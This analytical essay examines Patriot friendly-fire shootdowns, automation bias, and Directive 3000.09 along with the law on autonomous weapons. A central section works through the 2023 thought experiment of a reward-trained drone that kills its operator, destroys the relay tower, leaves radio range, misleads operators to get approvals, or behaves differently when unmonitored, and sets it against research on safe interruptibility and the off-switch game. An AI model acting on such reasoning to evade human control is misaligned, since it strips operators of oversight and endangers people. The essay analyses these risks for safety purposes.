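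According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which suggests a deliberate decision to fire. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, supports Hawley's version. Riggs, a television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for it. They told him that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery. The crew could have called up the contact's speed to help distinguish an aircraft from a missile, but the Patriots launched before anyone could check.

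The accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command described an aircraft that soldiers mistook for a missile. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track when there was no missile, and that the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for one. Better transponders can help prevent such accidents if software mislabels an aircraft, but probably not if the track corresponds to no object. According to Riggs, investigators could not easily reconstruct the events because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

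On either account, agreement between the batteries was weak evidence, because they used the same kind of radar and software. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was too isolated to correct its mistake, and better communications would probably have saved the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, communications contributed to the loss, because the units involved passed the mistake to each other.

In other cases, soldiers caught such errors. A battery about 100 miles further south saw the symbol for White's lead aircraft change to a missile and was ordered to launch. It had more time, and its officers held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen supposed missiles at once. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the screen and did not fire.

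### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. If the software had misclassified one friendly flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have produced about as many false alarms as there were real missiles to engage.

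Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 friendly flights. Of the eleven supposed missiles it engaged, two (18%) were friendly aircraft. The 18% figure is more useful than the rate per flight for judging how much a crew should trust an alarm, although eleven cases are too few for a precise estimate.

The board nevertheless judged the missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and the attacking missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces. It criticised crews' use of a largely automatic procedure, suited to heavy missile attacks, while many friendly aircraft were flying. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

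### Hawley's explanation

Hawley traced the shootdowns to Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode, but it changed its practice in 1991 because ballistic missiles move too fast for an operator to approve every step. Afterwards it reduced its crews' experience and training.

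Hawley's main point is that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the crew have to notice a problem, understand it and intervene. Hawley thinks it is often unreasonable to expect anyone to do this reliably.

Training had made the crews less likely to question the system. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything in the air. Hawley adds that crews practised rote drills and learned to trust Patriot without question.

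Crews also had limited expertise. A British press report in the AI Incident Database described the crew that shot down the Tornado as inexperienced, while the RAF board described them as fully trained. Both descriptions could be right, since according to Hawley, training concentrated on certifying crews for duty, and soldiers did not stay in the job long enough to become highly skilled. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

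Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence, explains part of this. It fits the F/A-18 case fairly well, since the speed data was available and nobody looked at it in time. It fits the Tornado case less well, because the Patriot crew looked for contrary evidence by challenging the contact, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm the label. The word "bias" also suggests a fault in the operators' thinking, although they were doing what the Army had taught them.

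Hawley proposed three remedies:

- Users should accept that the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it.
- Crews should train on hard cases that stretch their understanding of the system, over a long enough period to become experts.
- Developers should test prototypes with expert users while there is still time to change the design.

Hawley wanted to keep automatic mode because operators who insisted on checking everything could be overwhelmed in a mass attack by ballistic missiles. The Army adopted some of his advice. It added oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught soldiers to question the system's labels. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

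His claim to have foreseen the shootdowns is hard to check because he never published the first version of his warning, written in 1992, and the published version, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco's *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), already mentions the errors of 2003. He also concedes that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error much better than their timing or number. Still, the RAF board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, which makes his explanation more convincing than one that blames two careless crews.

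### Has automation hollowed out human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue more broadly that human control of air defence systems has become "meaningless". They catalogued 28 systems and studied failures involving four of them, including Patriot and the systems that shot down airliners over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. They argue that the systems are too fast and complex for operators to really deliberate, and that the operator's part in specific decisions to fire has shrunk over the decades as militaries have handed more tasks to machines.

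They think this has created an unspoken norm, in which governments treat a minimal human role as acceptable because so many existing weapons already work that way. This norm could then undercut diplomatic efforts to require meaningful human control in law. Bode and Watts name three things that operators need if their control is to be real, and the crews of 2003 lacked most of them:

| What the operator needs | Tornado | F/A-18 |
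|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the system works and fails | Little training in spotting false alarms | False tracks were familiar, but their cause was not, and an officer misjudged the effect of his order |
| Knowledge of the situation | No access to the wider air picture | Reports from other units, which repeated the error |
| Ability to question the machine's output | About a minute, and an identification check that failed | Seconds, with the speed data unread |

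The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 could be blamed on failures of identification, training and procedures rather than on automation. The evidence for this is strong in the Tornado's case. The RAF board concluded that a working encrypted transponder would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot. Friendly fire also happens without automation. On the day the Tornado was lost, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at Nasiriyah. *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (U.S. Air Force, 2004) cites poor communications and a battle plan that had changed during the fighting.

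In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. According to Janes, the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship and poor cohesion in its group. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck (2025) reported a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. But a cruiser's combat system is highly automated, so the case does not show how people would perform without such a system.

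Friendly fire also destroyed three American F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026, according to US congressional data in Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026). New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connected the incident with AI, but sources familiar with the first reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot who had fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026).

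These cases show that friendly fire can happen without automation, but not that automation is harmless. Comparing error rates would require knowing how often people and machines had the chance to fire on friendly forces and did not. The sceptic's explanation also overlaps with Bode and Watts's, because poor training can make supervision empty, as can a procedure that leaves an officer unsure what his order will do.

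Bode and Watts have good evidence that the two batteries' crews had little real control over what they shot at. Four failures are weaker evidence for their claim that human control has eroded over decades, because a study of failures leaves out the crews who caught an error in time. The Air Force also tightened human control after the F/A-18 was lost. It took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and still controlled their engagements in 2017. Bode and Watts accept that militaries have made tactical changes, but argue that they have never seriously reconsidered whether to keep adding automation. They and Hawley agree that better training is necessary but will not solve the problem.

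### From defending against aircraft to attacking air defences

Suppression crews face a version of the Patriot crews' identification problem that is harder in one respect. Aircraft usually carry transponders that can answer a challenge, but ground radars usually have no equivalent, so suppression crews have to know where friendly batteries are. The coalition had about 60 Patriot units in 2003, and they moved with the army. An assessor without their current positions would treat each one as an unexplained missile radar.

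Units also need to tell each other about software faults. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but the Army did not tell the units in Kuwait that supported the Marines, according to an internal report that Riggs quotes. Uncrewed wingmen with identical software could all repeat the same error throughout a campaign, so a crew that finds a fault needs a quick way to warn everyone else.

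A mixed chain of command could repeat the problem with the order to bring the launchers to ready. A flight lead might tell a machine wingman to prepare a weapon without realising that the wingman already has permission to use it. Designers could prevent this by separating the orders for preparation and release, and by requiring the wingman to report what it will do next before it accepts either one.

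The argument for automatic mode applies much less well to attacks on air defences. A crew defending against a ballistic missile cannot postpone its arrival, and if they hesitate, the people they protect may die. An attacker can often wait for a camera image, send the other aircraft by another route or come back the next day, so requiring consent usually does less harm. In Hawley's view, the Air Force in effect removed Patriot from the fight when it took away the system's authority to fire, because approval would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. An uncrewed aircraft that needed approval to attack could still search for radars and report them while it waited.

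Crews on a planned strike may also be less prone to boredom, since they have a few busy hours, while Patriot crews watched their screens around the clock. But supervising a drone that circles for most of a day waiting for a radar to appear would recreate the conditions Hawley describes.

An attacker is less free to wait when a radar locks on to a crewed aircraft. The crew may have only seconds to respond, and an uncrewed wingman might respond sooner. This part of suppression is the closest to Patriot's task, and it is where automatic attack is most tempting. But a wingman allowed to attack any unidentified missile radar that locked on to its leader could have attacked the same American battery on 24 March 2003.

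## The thought experiment of a drone that attacks its operator

In 2003, an F-16 pilot hit an American Patriot radar by mistake. In 2023, a US Air Force colonel told a conference about a suppression drone that attacked its own side because doing so raised its score. The story was a thought experiment, though many people took it for a test result. Its reasoning still deserves a closer look than it got in the news coverage.

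### The story and its correction

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at the Royal Aeronautical Society's summit in London, held on 23 and 24 May 2023. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, gives the society's own account of his talk. He described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy missile sites, and a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". The drone earned points by destroying sites. A "no-go" meant fewer points, so the drone killed the operator, he said. When the trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

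Hamilton described this in the first person ("We were training it in simulation"), so readers understandably believed him. DefenseScoop (2023) recounted the headlines about a "killer" drone that soon followed. On 2 June the society added a notice to its page. According to the notice, quoted in Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", and the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI in this way, even in simulation, but that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

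The Air Force also denied that the test had taken place. Its spokesperson Ann Stefanek told reporters, "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation," according to Navy Times (2023). She also said that the remarks were "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Her claim that the remarks were taken out of context fits poorly with Hamilton's admission that he had described the thought experiment wrongly.

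The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* cautioned that a headquarters press office might not know about an obscure virtual test at Hamilton's base in Florida. But Hamilton would presumably have known, and he withdrew the claim. Full Fact could not trace who had devised the thought experiment and found no evidence that the events took place, so the story's value depends entirely on its argument.

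### Four premises and a hidden one

The argument has four premises:

1. The machine learns from reward. It tries actions, receives a score and comes to favour the actions that score well, a method known as reinforcement learning.
2. The reward counts only destroyed sites.
3. Refusals lower the score.
4. The machine can affect its supervisor, or the link to its supervisor.

Suppose there are ten sites worth one point each, and the operator refuses permission for three. A drone that obeys earns seven points, and one that ignores the refusals earns ten. The operator may have refused because the three sites were friendly or civilian, but the drone still misses three points by obeying. If a refusal physically blocks the shot, the drone cannot ignore it, but it can still gain the three points by preventing refusals from arriving.

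A drone could attack its operator without malice and without understanding what an operator is. *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a paper on interrupting learning machines, points out that a machine need not know that it has a kill switch. By trial and error, it may lock a door or disable the operator, and the trial then lasts longer and earns more reward.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a harmless version of the problem. A simulated agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. On the way it must enter a square where, half of the time, an interruption freezes it until the episode ends after 100 steps. An agent that walks straight ahead therefore has an even chance of finishing with minus 100 points. If it first makes a detour to a button that disables the interruption, it loses only one point for each extra step, so an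 agent scores higher on average by disabling its own off switch.

Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning programs on a set of such puzzles. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on a hidden score that measured the behaviour the designers wanted. The researchers expected this, because neither program could learn about the hidden score.

Hamilton's version also needs a fifth, unstated premise, that the drone can fire without a "go". He described an arrangement that sounds like consent, but a dead operator cannot consent. If the weapon stayed locked until a human approved each attack, a drone that killed its operator at the start would earn nothing instead of seven points. Destroying the tower would lose it just as many points. These attacks raise the drone's score only if the lack of a reply counts as permission, or if the "go" is merely a message that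 the software can disregard. The War Zone similarly asked whether the drone had somehow been free to rewrite its own limits.

So the story is a much better argument against letting a learning machine attack unless vetoed than against letting it attack with enforced consent.

### Why a penalty does not repair the objective

The trainers in the story respond to the operator's death by deducting points for it. If they deduct five, killing the operator earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, fewer than the seven for obeying, so the penalty works on this mission. But on a mission with six refusals, obeying earns only four points, so the drone again scores higher by killing the operator.

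A 100-point penalty would deter the drone from killing its operator, but destroying the tower would still earn the full ten points. If the trainers penalised that too, the drone could fly behind a ridge where the radio does not reach, or fire before the operator had time to answer. Each of these tactics gains the drone three points until the trainers think of it and penalise it. Leike and colleagues describe listing every safety constraint as laborious and brittle. Even a large penalty can fail to deter an act that only risks killing the operator. If an act silences the operator and has a 2% chance of killing them, the drone loses two points on average from the 100-point penalty but gains three from silencing the operator.

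The trainers could address the fault more directly by changing what earns points, for example by deducting two points for every refused site that the drone destroys. The drone would then lose points by ignoring a refusal, but it could still gain points by preventing one, because destroying a site that nobody had refused would earn a full point.

Alternatively, the drone could score points only for sites that the operator had approved. Killing the operator would then gain it nothing, but it could still raise its score from seven to ten by getting approval for the other three sites, for instance by reporting with certainty that a doubtful radar was a missile unit. Nobody at the control station would die, and the records would show ten approved attacks. This version is probably more worrying when a machine assesses threats, because its reports may be all that the operator sees.

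The War Zone asked why anyone would deduct points for such attacks instead of blocking them outright, for example with a geofence, a software boundary that the drone or its weapons may not cross. A block outside the learned software is stronger than a penalty because the drone cannot offset it by destroying more sites. But a geofence around the control station does not protect a relay aircraft that the designers forgot to include. A weapon lock that opens only with a current approval would cover more cases, although it would not stop the drone from misleading the person who gives the approval.

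### Making the machine indifferent to interruption

One remedy is meant to remove the three-point gain itself. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) begins with a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half of the time, and if the robot is outside, a human has to shut it down and carry it in. Because the robot treats these interventions as part of the task, it learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

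Their solution is to override the machine's action, so that it appears to have chosen the new action itself, and to use a learning rule that ignores the override. The machine should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Two common learning rules differ on this point. Both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

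Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leaving it aside for now, suppose that a drone approaches a site where it could strike for one point, but the operator makes it turn away for none. Q-learning assigns the approach a value of one point, because striking was the best action available, while Sarsa assigns it zero, because the drone turned away. After many refusals, a drone that uses Sarsa would learn to favour situations without refusals. A drone that uses Q-learning would value the mission at ten points whether or not the operator can interrupt, so it would gain nothing by attacking the operator. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

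Two of those conditions matter for weapons. First, the refusal has to replace the drone's action. If the drone tries to fire and the weapon fails to release, the drone could learn that shots fail while the operator is in contact, which restores the old incentive. Second, the proof requires that interruptions sometimes fail during learning, though less and less often, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with a live missile. Some must fail because a machine that people always stop at the same point never learns what happens after that point.

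The main objection is that Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward is correct and try only to keep interruptions from distorting it. In Hamilton's story, the reward itself is wrong. An indifferent drone learns nothing from the three refusals, still values each refused site at one point, and may go back to attack it when the override ends. It also has no reason to stay in contact, so it will fly out of radio range if that is the shortest route to the next site.

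### Treating a refusal as information

Another remedy makes the refusal valuable to the machine. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If U is the action's true value to the human, the three choices are worth:

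- acting at once: the average of U;
- switching off: 0;
- waiting: the average of U or 0, whichever is higher in each case.

If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never the worse choice, because the human allows good actions and stops bad ones.

If destroying each of the three refused sites in the ten-site example really does two points of harm, a drone that ignores the refusals now earns 7 − 6 = 1 point, while one that obeys them earns seven. A drone that cannot tell the sites apart does best by asking the operator, and killing the operator would remove its best source of information about which sites to leave alone.

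The main objection is that people make mistakes and machines can be overconfident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Suppose the drone's confidence that a site is a real target is p, and the operator gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the site is a real target or not. Asking is then worth p(1 − e) − 2(1 − p)e, and attacking without asking is worth p − 2(1 − p). For a single site:

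| Drone's confidence | Attack without asking | Ask an operator who never errs | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 46% |
| 92% | 0.76 | 0.92 | 15% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

A drone that is only 70% sure it is right should defer to almost any operator, but if it is 99% sure, it should bypass an operator who errs 3% of the time. The people who labelled soldiers by hand in the reconnaissance experiment had an error rate far above 3%.

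The danger is greater if the drone is overconfident, as it can be when an assessor calibrated on a test range is used on a real mission. The drone should then ask before attacking, but it would calculate that it didn't need to. Designers could set a larger penalty for wrong attacks. With a penalty of 20 points instead of two, a drone with 92% confidence would never attack without asking. But a person would have to choose the penalty correctly, which is the difficulty the approach was meant to ease.

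Later papers also address human fallibility. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that the robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. The table's bottom row suggests why some uncertainty may not be enough to make the robot do so.

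Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that too much uncertainty makes a robot ineffective, and that their model treats the human as the only source of information. A drone with a good camera might calculate that it would do better to cut the link to its operator, inspect the site and then decide.

### Which machines the argument fits

The argument does not apply to scripted weapons, because its first premise is false for them. HARM, the Harpy and the Patriot of 2003 follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. They have no score to raise, and an operator's refusal does not change how they behave next time. They can still attack their own side by mistake, as Patriot did.

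Software that learns only to label radar signals loosely meets the first premise, since it learns from scored examples, but it cannot act on the operator. It becomes a concern if engineers later train it on how often operators approve its proposals.

The premises could all hold for software that learns to fly and fight by reward. The designers decide whether the reward counts only destroyed sites, and competent ones would include more. The fourth premise is harder to meet than it seems in the story, because somebody would have to put an operator and a tower that the drone could hit into the simulator. A drone cannot learn to attack an operator who does not exist in its training, and if engineers stop the learning before deployment, it cannot learn this in the air either. But any realistic simulator contains hills, radio range and delays. Bad training is therefore more likely to produce a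 drone that drifts out of contact before it reaches doubtful targets than one that bombs its own control station.

Software that plans from general knowledge of the world might work out such tricks without first discovering them by chance in training. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some AI agents had exceeded the authority people had given them.

Testing might miss the problem because trials cover limited conditions and because the drone might behave differently when supervised. In another puzzle by Leike and colleagues, an agent is punished for crossing a certain square only when a supervisor is present, and it can tell whether one is. It can score best by avoiding the square under supervision and using it as a shortcut otherwise. For a drone, a dead radio link is a clear sign that nobody is supervising. Testers should therefore cut the link without warning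 on some flights and check whether the drone behaves differently from when the operator is watching.

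## Law, policy and responsibility for the decision to attack

Policy, as well as testing, governs what an armed drone does after losing its radio link. The main US rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It requires designers of drones with semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that the drones will not select new targets by themselves when communications fail. The directive is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

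### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A weapon that needs an operator's consent for each target is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that selects a target and fires unless an operator vetoes the attack is autonomous. The wording is close to Scharre and Horowitz's, and Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive's 2012 version.

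HARM is semi-autonomous because a crew fires it at a particular radar. The Harpy is harder to classify, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it "arguably" autonomous. The doubt is over what counts as a "specific target group", for which the Pentagon's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. One missile battery might qualify, but every radar of a certain type in a wide area would not, so a Harpy on an open search should count as autonomous.

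Just Security also describes a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks. A mobile missile battery poses the same problem when its radar and launchers drive off separately. The operator who selected that battery did not select a similar vehicle that the weapon finds in the next village.

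The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its special review only if they have no autonomous mode. The Mini Harpy, which IAI offers with full autonomy as an option, would therefore need the review even if its users always kept a human in control.

### The review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons need this special review on top of the usual testing and legal checks. Senior Pentagon officials and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to approve a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal check. The exemptions cover:

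- semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they engage objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that engage objects to defend deployed drones;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

Jamming a radar is usually non-lethal and non-kinetic, so an aircraft that jams autonomously may need no special review. The exemption for defending drones, which dates from 2023, seems to allow two readings. The narrow reading covers only shooting down whatever is attacking the drone, while the broad one might also cover a wingman that destroys a missile radar threatening another drone, as long as a human is watching and can intervene.

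The Department of Defense directive may not cover a machine threat assessor. It excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, and software that ranks radars for a human in a command post is probably not a weapon, even though people may attack whatever it ranks first. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole sequence from detection to attack as a weapon system. Reviews would then cover software that advises people or filters information for them, but a careless definition could also require senior officials to approve map displays.

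Outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the review is. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon would not comment on the process for any particular weapon, but it described a new working group that helps developers find out whether their system needs the review.

### Judgement and control

A weapon's design must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, whether or not the weapon needs the special review. CNAS (2023) stressed in an annotated copy of the directive that this language had not changed since 2012. The Pentagon has never defined the phrase precisely, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the rewrite of the directive a missed opportunity to clarify it.

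The phrase is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level varies with the circumstances. This is reasonable, because a ship's crew under missile attack and a planner with a day to spare need different procedures. But the phrase alone gives a reviewer no criterion for rejecting a weapon.

Campaigners and many governments instead demand "meaningful human control". Both this and the American standard of human judgement are vague, but they can lead to different results. A crew that studies an area carefully before launching a Harpy has exercised judgement, but after launch it cannot control which matching radar the weapon attacks. A government can therefore defend the Harpy more easily under the American standard than under one that requires control until impact.

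### The rules in force in December 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for faster adoption of military AI. The deadline fell at the start of September, but no new version was publicly known by early December, so the text of January 2023 is probably still in force. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued an update without publicity.

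In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg obtained and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reported. The doctrine describes a possible move from people starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", but it does not repeal the directive. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for ethical guidelines without providing them.

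Congress might turn parts of the directive into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate defence bill that would make the review a legal requirement and define what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control. On a plain reading, a Harpy that nobody can recall would be unlikely to meet these conditions. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reported on 17 November that the House had passed its bill by 216 to 212 and the full Senate had not taken up its own. Staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not finish.

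Written rules also depend on people to apply them. The Department of Defense requires weapons that use AI to follow its strategy for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a GAO survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the survey is better evidence of weak administration than of unlawful weapons.

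### Whether the law requires a human to approve each shot

No treaty in force contains a general rule that a person must approve each shot, though many people, including some with military experience, believe that the law requires this. Official statements encourage the belief. NDTV reports that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is a claim about American practice.

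The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The protocol places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so people have to make the legal judgements. It does not specify how long before the explosion they must make them, or how many targets one decision may cover.

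Someone who launches a weapon must predict its effects well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. This becomes harder the longer the weapon searches and the wider the area it covers. Beyond some point the person can no longer make that judgement, and many lawyers think existing law already forbids such an attack. The law can therefore restrict how a force uses a loitering munition such as the Harpy without requiring anyone to approve its final dive, and human approval does not make an unlawful attack lawful.

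### What recognising a radar does not settle

Three rules govern an attack on an air defence site.

Distinction means attacking only military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A missile unit's radar almost always qualifies in wartime, but a civilian airport's radar qualifies only if the enemy puts it to military use, as Libya did in 2011. The radar may transmit the same signal before and after that use begins, so even software that identifies it perfectly cannot determine from the signal whether it has become a lawful target.

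The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Civilians include the people in the flats next to the radar but not the soldiers who operate it. If airliners also depend on the radar, planners should consider the danger to their passengers, although lawyers disagree about how remote an indirect effect must be before planners can ignore it.

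The military advantage of a strike depends on plans that a seeker cannot detect. In the valley example, destroying the radar at 14:10 might save a transport aircraft and everyone aboard. Once the transports have another route, the same strike gains much less, and harm that was acceptable earlier may now be excessive. The law gives no formula for weighing harm against military advantage. A machine that weighed them would apply values that a person had chosen beforehand, possibly for quite different circumstances.

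Civilians often live and work close to military sites. In 2026 the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside an Iranian naval base in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. The strike is not known to have involved an autonomous weapon or a radar, but a radar on such a base would transmit the same signal whether or not anyone was in the school.

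The rule of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. Suppose planners send a weapon to the position of a launcher that has since driven away, and a family's lorry is now parked there. An operator watching through the weapon's camera can notice the lorry and cancel the attack. If the weapon has no camera or data link, its users have to take all their precautions before launch, mainly by limiting the area and time in which it can attack. If jamming would protect transport aircraft as well as a missile would, the rule favours jamming when people live beside the radar.

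A force whose weapon had no link to an operator might argue that it could not feasibly check the target again. Critics can answer that the force created this problem by choosing that weapon. The critics have the better argument if a supervised weapon such as the Harop was available and would have worked, because the duty of precaution also covers the choice of weapon. Their argument is weaker if enemy jamming would have cut the Harop's link.

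### Are radars the most acceptable target?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can make a stronger case for attacking radars than for most other uses. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The target is equipment, so the weapon does not have to judge whether a person is a fighter or a civilian.
2. A military radar identifies itself by transmitting a signal that few civilian objects produce.
3. Radars often stand away from civilians, and a small warhead does limited damage.
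4. Suppression is dangerous for crews, and the enemy can jam the link to a remote operator.
5. Armed forces have had such weapons since the 1990s without a known disaster.

The weapon may kill radar crews, even though it does not search for people and so avoids one of the hardest tasks for software. The crews are usually lawful targets, so the objection to killing them this way is more moral than legal. Someone who thinks that a human should decide on each killing has little reason to make an exception for a machine that was aiming at the vehicle.

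The premise about signals is strongest in open war against a type of radar that only the enemy owns. It fails if both sides or a neutral neighbour use the same type, because even a perfect identification of the radar type would then lead to the wrong attack. An enemy who knows that a machine will attack certain signals can also choose where those signals appear.

Many early-warning radars stand on remote hills, but mobile units may hide among buildings. Weapons also miss, as when anti-radiation missiles landed in Bulgaria in 1999.

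Danger to crews is a reason to remove the pilot from the aircraft, but a remote operator can still choose the targets. Only jamming is a reason to let the machine choose them, and even then an attacker can often wait or send the other aircraft by a different route.

The good record is weak evidence, because reports of combat rarely establish which mode a weapon was in or what it hit by mistake.

Another objection is that accepting autonomous attacks on radars might lead governments to accept them on vehicles and then people. Bode and Watts argue that existing air defence weapons have already accustomed governments to a minimal human role. The risk of such a precedent would not make a particular attack on a radar wrong, and a treaty could allow autonomous attacks on radars but prohibit them on vehicles and people. A government that wants to rely on that limit should help to put it in writing.

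The argument justifies a short search during open war in an area with few civilians and no similar civilian, neutral or friendly radars, but not an hours-long search of a populated province.

### The treaty talks of 2026

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration, area and scale, for example by allowing attacks only on objects that are military by nature and only where there are no civilians. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off in time. An anti-radar weapon might fall outside both bans, but a Harpy without a link to an operator would not meet the recommendation on supervision.

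Austria, Brazil, Mexico and many other states want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and most of them favour a similar mix of bans and limits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026. The United States and Russia oppose binding rules. American diplomats have long argued that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more precise, so a premature ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of a treaty reply that states interpret the existing rules too differently, and that general rules about attacks do not specify what a human must do.

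A state can oppose a treaty without opposing all discussion. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* reports that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024.

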